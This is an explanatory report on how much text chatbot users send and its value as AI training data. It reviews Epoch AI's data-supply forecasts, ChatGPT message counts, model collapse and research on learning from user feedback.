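# Chatbot User Conversations as a Source of AI Training Data

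## What did the main study of the training-data supply say about user conversations?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. People type questions into it, paste in documents and code, and tell it when an answer is wrong. The company that runs the chatbot keeps logs of these exchanges and may train later models on them if the law and its own terms allow it. The logs matter as a possible source of training data because the usual source, human writing on the public web, is finite and developers use more of it every year.

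Researchers measure text in tokens, the units a language model reads. A token is often a piece of a word, and in English it averages about 0.8 of a word. Tokens in a chatbot log can be counted in three ways. User-side tokens are everything a person sends, typed or pasted. Model-side tokens are everything the chatbot writes back. Processed tokens are everything the system reads or writes, and their number grows quickly in a long conversation because the model rereads the earlier turns at each new message.

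Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training uses much smaller sets of examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model behaves. The fear of running out of text is mostly about pretraining, and it comes from a regularity that Hoffmann and colleagues described in *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022): for a given amount of computation, a developer gets the best model by using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Together these give a dataset size D for any amount of computation C:

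D = √(20C / 6)

A training run with 100 times the computation therefore calls for ten times the text.

### From web pages to a date

Whether that much text exists depends on the data stock (all the text of a given kind that exists at one time) and the flow (the new text people produce each year). Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to measure both, and to forecast when training runs would use as much text as exists, in *Will we run out of data?* They worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, and rewrote the paper in 2024 with a new method.

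The 2024 version starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. To estimate the size of Google's index, the team searched for 100 words whose frequency in a large sample of web text they knew, then worked back from the number of results. This gave about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so these central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team also ran a simulation that carried the uncertainty in each input through to the result, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

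As a check, the study also estimated the supply from the number of internet users. By this estimate, people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach, had accumulated about 3,100 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. Repeating data increases the effective supply. Muennighoff and colleagues had found in *Scaling data-constrained language models* (2023) that training on a dataset repeatedly can be as useful as having one 3 to 15 times larger. The Epoch team lowered the top of that range to 5, since reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and tripling the result gives about 300 trillion, the effective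 stock that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave in their summary of the paper, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The two adjustments nearly cancel, but each is uncertain by a factor of several.

The largest known training datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Across some 80 language models from 2010 onward, dataset size had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The team gave this trend equal weight with a second projection, which derived dataset size from expected growth in computing power. Under the team's assumptions, the stock grows by at most 10% a year, far more slowly than the datasets. The median projection was that datasets would reach the size of the full stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. At that point a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which corresponds to roughly 400 trillion tokens under the formula above.

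"Full use" is the point at which a single training run needs as much text as the whole effective stock. The researchers did not expect progress to stop there. The date also depends on how developers train. Many "overtrain", meaning they feed a smaller model more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Overtraining by a factor of 5 brings full use forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 brings it to 2025. Meta had overtrained its Llama 3 70B model about tenfold.

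The 2028 estimate is also uncertain because the projection has changed before. The 2022 version of the paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date moved to 2028 because researchers found that carefully filtered web text works better than hand-picked collections of books and papers, and that repeating text during training does little harm.

Epoch AI's later forecasts were less pessimistic about the total supply of data. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) added images, video and audio to the count and estimated a supply equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, put dataset growth at 2.7 times a year and the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI still thought training runs could use up that stock before 2030,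 but it did not expect data as a whole to run out, because models can also learn from other media and from synthetic data, meaning text that models write themselves. It gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems, for which tens of millions of tokens of human-made material led to trillions of generated tokens. On that evidence, a source of human text much smaller than the web can still be useful in post-training.

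### The 100 billion words a day

The 2024 paper mentions user conversations only in passing, and the number that looks most relevant to them counts the words OpenAI generated rather than what users wrote. In a passage on synthetic data, Villalobos and colleagues cited a report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 36.5 trillion words a year, not far from their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl, the open archive of web pages behind most public training sets.

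The figure goes back to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2024. As Telangana Today's *OpenAI generates 100 billion daily words, says Sam Altman* (2024) reported, Altman set it beside an estimate of 100 trillion words a day for all the people on Earth. These are model-side tokens, about 125 billion of them a day. They put no number on what users wrote to get those answers. (In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI gave the same figure as 100 billion tokens, which is a fifth too low if Altman meant words.)

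The 2024 figure is also long out of date. *Output per frontier AI model* quotes Altman suggesting in December 2025 that an AI company might be generating something like 10 trillion tokens a day. That is 80 times the 2024 figure, and a year at that rate would exceed Epoch's estimate for the entire web. But it is a loose order of magnitude for an unnamed company, and it too counts output. Training repeatedly on model-written text risks model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy. The same collection quotes Altman as saying in July 2024 that one small model, GPT-4o mini, was "processing" more than 200 billion tokens a day. If he used the word precisely, that figure combines what the model read with what it wrote, so it can't be used to estimate the number of tokens from users either.

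### Private messages and closed platforms

The paper discusses private text at more length. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the closed platforms Facebook, Instagram and Twitter from user numbers, posting rates and average post lengths, and used the open site Reddit as a check. They divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such sites. Dividing Facebook's 100 trillion tokens by its 3.6% share gives about 3,000 trillion, while the same calculation for Reddit gives only 140 trillion. They settled on an average of 760 trillion and expected their estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

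The study estimated that instant messaging produces 165 trillion tokens a year, with a stock of over a quadrillion. It based this on the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020 and an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words, which it converted to 4.5 tokens.

That conversion is a mistake. The paper multiplies 5.66 words per message by 0.8, but a token is smaller than a word, so a message must contain more tokens than words. Dividing by 0.8 gives about 7 tokens per message and a flow of about 260 trillion tokens a year. The stock should rise in the same proportion, to perhaps 1.6 quadrillion. The paper's email estimate correctly divides, converting 50 words to about 62 tokens, for a total of 625 trillion. The problem with that total is that it covers a single year, yet the paper compares it with the accumulated stock of closed platforms.

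In May 2024, the blog Educating Silicon published an estimate of the world's text, whose assumptions about private messages can be compared with Epoch's. It halved the reported message volume to allow for group chats, which left 100 billion messages a day across all the big apps, and assumed that companies store three-quarters of them for about three years. For email, it excluded spam and counted messages with multiple recipients only once, which left 11 billion a day, and assumed a five-year archive.

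| Trillions of tokens | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Instant messages, per year | 165 (about 260 corrected) | about 285 |
| Instant messages, stored | over 1,000 | 650 |
| Email, per year | 625 | about 240 |
| Email, stored | no estimate | 1,200 |
| Facebook, stored | 100 | 140 |
| Messages to chatbots | no estimate | no estimate |

The corrected estimate of messaging flow is close to the blog's. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates use Meta's own message counts and nearly the same average message length. The two sources' estimates for storage and email differ by a factor of about two, mainly because of different guesses about how much data companies keep and how much of it is duplicate.

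Villalobos and colleagues estimated how long private text could delay a data shortage. They assumed about a quadrillion tokens each from closed platforms and messaging, and added the upper estimate for the indexed web. The total of 3 quadrillion would delay a shortage by about a year and a half compared with using the indexed web alone. Correcting the messaging figure adds only two or three months to that delay, because datasets grow 2.4-fold a year and soon outgrow any fixed addition.

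The authors doubted that developers would get even that much. They thought training on private messages would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media text is probably of much lower quality than web text. The data is also split among competing companies, so no single training run is likely to have all of it. Educating Silicon likewise described private messages as off limits to any responsible company.

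Not all of these doubts apply to chatbot logs in the same form. The split between rival companies plainly does, since each chatbot company has only its own users' conversations. Privacy is less clear-cut, because someone using a chatbot is at least writing to the company that would do the training, and what users have agreed to varies by service.

### What Epoch has counted

Villalobos and colleagues discussed users' messages to chatbots in one sentence of the 2024 paper, in a section on "other techniques". They wrote that models might learn from interacting with the real world, and that this "might include LLMs training on the messages received from users". They thought some learning of this kind would probably become necessary if AI is to go beyond what humans know about the world. So they valued the messages as a source of new knowledge, and did not estimate how much text they would supply.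 A footnote elsewhere in the paper shows how much typing a large supply of text would take: 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Chatbot users don't have to be paid, but they type for less than eight hours a day.

Pablo Villalobos, the lead author, came a little closer to the subject in interviews. In Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* (June 2024), he said that companies were increasingly trying to train on private data and pointed to a coming change in Meta's policy, which the article described as a plan to use people's interactions with chatbots on its platforms. Villalobos thought that if such efforts worked and private data proved about as useful as web text, the leading companies would quite likely have enough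 data to last until the end of the decade. This fits the paper, where a median of 2028 plus a year and a half comes to about 2030. Assuming that private data would be about as useful is a big assumption, though, given the doubts about quality raised in the paper.

By December Villalobos seemed less optimistic about extra data of any kind, and told Nature that even a tenfold increase in the stock would add only around three years of scaling. The estimate for proprietary text was now one quadrillion tokens, half the paper's total for platforms and messaging, but the estimated delay from using it was still a year and a half. The same article reported that in the most heavily used web sources, the share of tokens that site owners had closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024, which gave companies a reason to look harder at the data they already held.

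None of Epoch AI's main publications on the data supply, including the 2024 paper and its appendices, estimates how many tokens users write to chatbots. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI acknowledged that private data could raise the stock of text to 3,000 trillion tokens. In the footnotes, it said that private datasets are probably larger than public ones, but it set aside personal correspondence as an exotic source and did not mention chatbot logs. The data chapter of *AI in 2030* gives a figure for OpenAI's output but not for its users' input.

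Two Epoch AI publications on other questions give figures on chatbot use, but neither measures how much users write. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that people who used ChatGPT's app in November 2025 spent 17 minutes a day in it. *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) assumes, for its analysis of server load, that an ordinary request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That input includes earlier turns of the conversation and the operator's standing instructions as well as the user's new message, so multiplying 8,000 by the number of messages people send could overstate what users write many times over.

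## How many tokens do users send to chatbots, and how long would they last?

Multiplying two published figures gives a rough estimate of the quantity Epoch AI left out:

user-side tokens per year = messages per day × 365 × average tokens per message

OpenAI has published the first figure for ChatGPT. The second has to come from much smaller collections of conversations that researchers have made public, and it is far less reliable.

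### Messages per day

The best count comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and two American universities. ChatGPT users sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and a little over 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. A message is a single prompt of any length. The study covers only consumer accounts and excludes minors and logged-out users, so the true total was probably somewhat higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, who sent an average of 3.7 messages a day each.

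OpenAI's data releases for 2026 don't continue this series. *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the share of messages on each topic and ranks countries by messages per person, but it doesn't give a daily total. User numbers are easier to find. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) put the company at 900 million weekly users in late February and over a billion active users in July, counting all its products. Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, Adam Fry, as saying the number was 1.2 billion by November.

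If each user still sends 3.7 messages a day, 1.2 billion users send about 4.5 billion a day. This extrapolation may be low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Applying that increase to everyone would give 6.7 billion a day, but many users in the 2025 count had already been using ChatGPT for more than six months, so that count already included their increase.

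Fry also said that "search-like" queries to ChatGPT had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Google reported 14 billion searches a day in March 2025, so a fifth would be 2.8 billion. In mid-2025, about 24% of ChatGPT messages sought information and another 29% asked for practical guidance. If "search-like" covers both groups, ChatGPT would receive about 5.3 billion messages a day, and if it covers only the first, nearly 12 billion. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so 4.5 billion is the safer figure.

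### Tokens per message

The average length of a user message differs widely between two large public collections of chatbot conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 language models, and its prompts average 69.5 tokens. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains roughly a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to have their conversations published. Its user messages average 296 tokens. Both teams used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so the difference comes from what people sent.

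Neither group closely resembles ChatGPT's users. The LMSYS site let visitors compare two models' answers, so many were presumably testing models rather than getting something done. Coding and software were the most common topics, and Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. WildChat's users needed no account, and about a fifth of the conversations came from the United States, with a quarter from Russia and China combined. In a sample of its English conversations, 62% were requests for creative writing or other writing help. On ChatGPT, writing of every kind made up 21.4% of consumer messages in September 2026, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

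A later and larger release of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, has even longer prompts. *Search Arena* (2025) found that they were, on average, about ten times as long as the prompts people typed into a chatbot with web search. But some of this traffic may not be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection and excluded data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. So the earlier average of about 300 is a more reasonable upper figure.

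Most messages are far shorter than either average. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a newer collection, the median user prompt was 13 tokens, while replies centred around 561. The yearly total depends on the mean, which a few very long messages can raise a great deal, so using the median of 13 in the formula would give too low a figure, only 12 trillion tokens a year. In WildChat, the standard deviation was 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean.

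Many of the long messages probably contain text that the user pasted in. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of the Chatterji study from the United Nations University, reports that two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text the user supplied. Writing was then 24% of messages, so about 16% of all messages were requests of this kind. Suppose each of those came with a 500-word document, about 625 tokens, and every other message had 30 tokens. The average would be about 125 tokens, and the pasted documents would account for four-fifths of all the text. (The lengths are invented, but they show how heavily the average depends on what people paste.)

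The average has probably changed since these collections were made, though it is hard to say in which direction. Chatbots accept much longer inputs than they did in 2023, which should raise it, but people use ChatGPT less for tasks that involve pasting text. Rijo reports that between July 2024 and September 2026, writing's share of consumer messages fell from 34.1%, and the share for help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, and describing a picture usually takes few words.

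### A year of messages

At 2.5 billion messages a day, a round figure for mid-2025, people send about 912 billion messages a year. That would be 64 trillion tokens a year if each message had 70 tokens, or 274 trillion if each had 300. At the 4.5 billion messages a day extrapolated for late 2026, the total would be 115 to 490 trillion tokens a year. All of these figures are for unfiltered text.

Typing speed offers a rough check on the range. The low estimate for 2025 is about 200 words per person per day across 700 million weekly users, and the high estimate is about 860. At 40 words a minute, the speed that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, typing 860 words takes 21 minutes. That is longer than the 17 minutes a day that people spent in ChatGPT's app in November 2025, which included time reading replies. If the high estimate is right, users must paste much of the text. Typing 200 words would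 take five minutes, so the low estimate is more plausible for text that people write themselves.

Other chatbots would add to the total, although no single developer could use all of it. Google and Meta have mostly publicised user numbers rather than message counts. Epoch AI found that 24% of registered US voters had used Google's Gemini in the past week, against 35% for ChatGPT, and that Gemini's users spent about 11 minutes a day in its app. If messages rise in proportion to users and minutes, Gemini received a little under half as much text as ChatGPT in late 2025, but this is a guess that combines American polling with worldwide app data. Meta says its assistant has a billion monthly users, a figure that is even harder to convert into messages because Epoch AI suspects that some of them activate it by accident inside WhatsApp or Instagram.

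### Why processed-token totals can't replace this estimate

AI companies often publicise how many tokens their systems process, but these totals are far higher than the number users send, mainly because they count earlier turns again each time the system rereads them. Zhao and colleagues encountered this repetition when they built WildChat. Each request to their server contained the entire conversation so far, and they used the repeated history to work out which turns belonged together.

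Take a conversation in which the user writes 100 tokens at each turn and the model replies with 400:

| Turn | New tokens from the user | Tokens the model reads | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,100 | 400 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Total | 400 | 3,400 | 1,600 |

After the four turns above, the system has processed 5,000 tokens, and the user has written 400. After ten turns, it would have processed 27,500, and the user would have written 1,000. Rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a few long conversations can account for most of the total. If the operator adds 2,000 tokens of standing instructions, which the system rereads every turn, the total for the four-turn conversation would rise to 13,000.

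Agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, widen the gap further. A person might ask for a bug fix in one sentence, after which the agent reads dozens of files, runs commands, reads the results and carries much of this text forward from step to step. Processed-token totals can also include traffic through an API, which lets other companies' software call a model directly. A retailer might use an API to sort a million product descriptions without anyone typing to a chatbot. Google also runs its models inside its search engine, so its company-wide total would include much more than Gemini conversations.

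A chatbot company's total token volume is a poor guide to how much its users write. In October 2024, Sam Altman reported that "token volume across our systems" at OpenAI had increased 50-fold since November 2023. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis of AI adoption, noted that ChatGPT's user numbers had grown only 2.5 to 3 times over the same period, and inferred that token volume per user might have risen by up to 20 times. It added that Altman had not specified whether he was counting input, output or both, and that longer replies could explain part of the increase. The estimate therefore doesn't show that each user was writing 20 times as much. Even the total number of messages, including those from new users, grew less than sixfold in the year to June 2025.

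### From tokens to time

How much time would this text buy? Suppose the largest training dataset grows by a factor g each year and will eventually need the whole existing stock S. Adding A tokens raises the limit from S to S + A, and the delay is the time the dataset takes to grow by that ratio:

years gained = log(1 + A / S) ÷ log(g)

Epoch's median estimate for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, and its growth factor is 2.4 a year. On those figures, the low mid-2025 estimate of 64 trillion user tokens would last log(1 + 64/510) ÷ log(2.4) = 0.135 years, or about seven weeks. The high estimate of 274 trillion would last 0.49 years, or about six months.

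The formula roughly reproduces Epoch's figures. Villalobos told Nature that a tenfold increase in the stock would add around three years, and the formula gives 2.6. For a stock of 3 quadrillion tokens, which would include private messages and closed platforms, it gives 2.0 years starting from the median estimate for the web and 1.3 years starting from a quadrillion tokens. The paper's figure of a year and a half lies between the two. An exact match is unlikely because Epoch's projection doesn't rest on the historical trend alone.

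A company could also use conversations from earlier years. If message numbers grew steadily between the known and extrapolated counts, ChatGPT users had sent roughly 2.2 trillion messages by November 2026, or 155 to 670 trillion tokens. The table gives the delay for this archive and for a single year's messages, at three rates of dataset growth. The first column assumes much slower growth, the middle column uses the rate from the 2024 paper, and the last uses the rate of 2.7 from Epoch AI's 2025 report.

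| Added text (trillions of tokens) | Growth of 1.5× a year | Growth of 2.4× a year | Growth of 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at the mid-2025 rate (64–274) | 3.5–13 months | 1.6–6 months | 1.4–5 months |
| One year at the late-2026 rate, extrapolated (115–490) | 6–20 months | 3–9 months | 2.5–8 months |
| All messages to November 2026, extrapolated (155–670) | 8–25 months | 4–11 months | 3–10 months |

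Slower dataset growth makes the same text last longer, since each year's increase in demand is smaller. If datasets stopped growing before they reached the limit, there would be no shortage.

The size of the web affects the estimate about as much as the length of the prompts. Assuming datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a year of messages at the mid-2025 rate would extend the supply of training data by five to sixteen months at the bottom of Epoch's range for the indexed web, 130 trillion tokens. At the top, 2,100 trillion, it would extend the supply by two to seven weeks.

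All these delays are based on adding a fixed number of messages, but people keep sending more. If the number of tokens users send grew faster than training datasets, which grow 2.4-fold a year, for long enough, conversations would supply a growing share of each new dataset and could eventually supply all of it. The number of messages grew faster than that between June 2024 and June 2025. Since then, the number of users has grown only about 1.5-fold a year, so unless each user is also sending many more or much longer messages, conversations are now growing more slowly than the datasets.

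New users can also increase the flow only so far. The 700 million weekly users of mid-2025 were about 10% of the world's adults. If every adult used ChatGPT as much as they did, people would send around 25 billion messages a day, or between 640 and 2,740 trillion tokens a year. One year of messages on that scale would delay a shortage by roughly one to two years. Once every adult was a user, the flow could grow only if people sent more or longer messages.

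These estimates assume that the company may train on every message and that chat text is as useful as web text, token for token. Neither is likely to be true. Let p be the permitted share of the text, which depends on opt-outs, business contracts and the law, and let u be the usable share, which depends on how many messages are duplicates or of little value. If u is measured relative to web text, so that u = 1 means chat text survives filtering equally well, the formula becomes:

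years gained = log(1 + u × p × A / S) ÷ log(g)

When the added text is small compared with the web, the delay shrinks almost in proportion to u × p. For example, if a company could use only half of the low estimate for 2025, the delay would fall from seven weeks to about three and a half.

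## What can a model learn from user conversations?

A developer can add chat logs to its pretraining corpus or use them in post-training as evidence of what people ask for and where answers fail. Nearly all the public research is about post-training.

### Conversations as pretraining text

No published experiment seems to have measured what user conversations add to pretraining at scale. Researchers could test this by training two large models on the same amount of text, with chat logs replacing some of the web pages for one of them, but those outside the chatbot companies don't have enough chat text. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) reports an average of 2.54 turns per conversation in WildChat. At about 300 tokens a message, WildChat's million conversations contain some 750 million tokens of user text, less than a ten-thousandth of the largest training sets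 of 2024. The chatbot companies have far more, but they don't appear to have published such a comparison.

The public collections give some idea of quality. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages by type. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests later in a conversation, 27% were retries with feedback or clarification, 5% repeated the same prompt, and 1% expressed approval. Opening requests averaged 725 characters, and retries with feedback averaged 272. A short correction can be very informative alongside the answer it corrects, but it is incomplete on its own.

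Repetition is also common. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) removed about a fifth of 478,498 English WildChat conversations as near-duplicates, leaving 384,336. A company's full logs may well contain more repetition, because with more users it is more likely that someone has already sent the same short request.

The training value of text that users paste into a chat is hard to judge, because it depends on where the text came from and nobody has published a breakdown by source. If the text comes from a public web page, the developer probably already has it. A private report or an unpublished program would be new, and probably better written than the message around it. Some pasted text will be another chatbot's output, so not everything users send is human writing.

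### A model of the user

Naous and colleagues came closest to treating user messages as text to predict, although they fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones. Ordinary chatbots learn to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but the team trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to write the user's next message, given the conversation so far and a one-line summary of what the user wanted.

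The result, UserLM-8b, predicted real users' messages much better than other models. On a separate collection of conversations, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between) was 7.4, against 20.8 for the best comparison model. It varied its opening requests about as much as real people do, revealed its goal gradually, and was far better than GPT-4o at recognising when a user would stop. An AI-text detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, against 90% for real users' messages and 3% for those of GPT-4o playing a user.

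GPT-4o also did worse as the assistant when UserLM played the user. It scored 57.4% on a set of short maths and programming tasks, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. The paper attributes the drop to UserLM's more realistic behaviour. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because UserLM left out about a quarter of the information in the task and often added requirements of its own.

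A simulated user of this kind can give an assistant unlimited practice. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this practice helps with real people. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and had 283 participants compare the results. The assistant that practised with a simulator trained on WildChat beat the original 58% of the time. One that practised with an ordinary model playing a user won 51% of the time, no better than chance. On a separate benchmark, the gains were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, with no clear difference in maths or coding. The users' text therefore taught the assistant more about dealing with people than about solving problems.

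Most of these results are based on WildChat, whose users may not be typical. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Matching two collections on topic, task and length barely reduced its accuracy. They also found that when an assistant is tested with a simulated user, its measured performance depends on which collection the simulated user was trained on.

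### Model-written replies and model collapse

The chatbot writes most of the text in a chat log, and training directly on that text can make a model worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on chatbot replies from WildChat. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than Qwen3-4B, and users had complained in more than half of the conversations.

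Model collapse is a slower problem. A model's output contains slightly too little of whatever was rare in its training text. A second model trained on that output has even less of it to learn from, and over several generations the rare material disappears and errors build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) by fine-tuning each generation of a small language model on text from the one before. When they kept 10% of the original human text in every round, the damage was minor.

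In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive models on earlier models' output, either replacing the old data at each round or adding the output to everything collected so far. In a simple regression model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while adding to it keeps the error below about 1.64 times (π²/6) that of the first round. Small language models behaved in the same way. A limit on the error doesn't show that the added output improves the model, however. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), also for simplified models, that even a small fixed share of synthetic text can stop larger datasets from improving performance.

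Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than a thousand language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They found that large training runs reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of the ordinary web text was replaced with web pages that a model had rephrased. Models trained on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch showed some of the decline that collapse theory predicts. Chat logs contain both kinds of text, since many replies edit or translate something the user supplied and many others are new. A developer that kept plenty of human text in the mix could probably use some replies without collapse, but they would add much less to the supply of training data than their token count suggests.

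### Learning from users' reactions

The replies become more useful when the developer also looks at what the user did next. Users may rephrase a request or correct an answer, for example, and researchers call such signs of satisfaction or failure implicit feedback. How common it is depends on the definition. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The figures from Jin and colleagues imply a higher share of follow-ups with feedback, about 36%, because they also counted clarifications and refinements.

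Kleine Buening and colleagues found a direct way to train on these messages. Their method computes how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, first with only the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added. The difference is the training signal:

A = log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

A user might ask for a yes or no, get a full sentence, and complain. When the model is given the complaint, it assigns a lower probability to the extra words in its answer than it did without it, so training discourages them. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, and training has little effect on the model.

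One study trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, coding and knowledge rose by about one point each. Training on a random WildChat sample of the same size raised the win rate less, to 50.7%, and slightly lowered coding and maths scores. Results also varied by model, with the smaller Qwen3-4B gaining eight points on AlpacaEval but losing about one on coding and maths.

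These before-and-after scores don't show how much the user's words contributed, since a model may improve just from practising on real requests. Three studies tested this more directly by giving a model the same task with and without the user's follow-up. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer revised answers over the originals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite 20,000 answers that users had complained about, then trained older models on the rewrites. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, only checked whether a model could repair a faulty answer, without training it.

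| Measure | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: AlpacaEval win rate | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Jin and colleagues: win rate on WildChat users' own requests | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench, short questions (Mistral 7B) | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildBench, long and complex requests (Mistral 7B) | 51.7 | 31.8 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues: real complaints resolved, larger model | 70% | 89% |
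| Don-Yehiya and colleagues: real complaints resolved, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Follow-ups helped most on tests close to the user's own request. They made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, which is unrelated to the particular user, and seriously hurt performance on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

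Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the models used as judges. They took real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which of the two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Benchmarks that rely on such judges could therefore miss real improvements. But their own measure counts an answer as fixed if it addresses the user's complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. On real conversations it also agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). And judge bias alone can't easily explain why scores from the same GPT-4 judge rose on MT-Bench but fell by 20 points on WildBench.

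Filtering also matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues used a reward model, a program trained to score answers, to discard revisions that were no better than the original. Their method gained 23.4 points on the users' own requests with this filter, compared with only 2.5 without it. The reward model had learned from other preference data, so the gain did not come from the users' corrections alone.

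Peng and colleagues trained reward models on user reactions, using 186,000 labelled examples extracted from WildChat. They then used the reward scores to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model. This is good evidence that user reactions can replace some paid annotation. But some labels were misleading, because users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team corrected 572 labels of this kind, about 0.3% of the total. Without that correction, the smaller reward model's score for recognising proper refusals fell from 90% to 29%.

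### Training on accepted suggestions

Some companies already train on how people use their products. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and Cursor uses those decisions for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The responses must come from people using the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tab runs more than 400 million times a day.

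The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main improvement was that fewer unwanted suggestions interrupted them.

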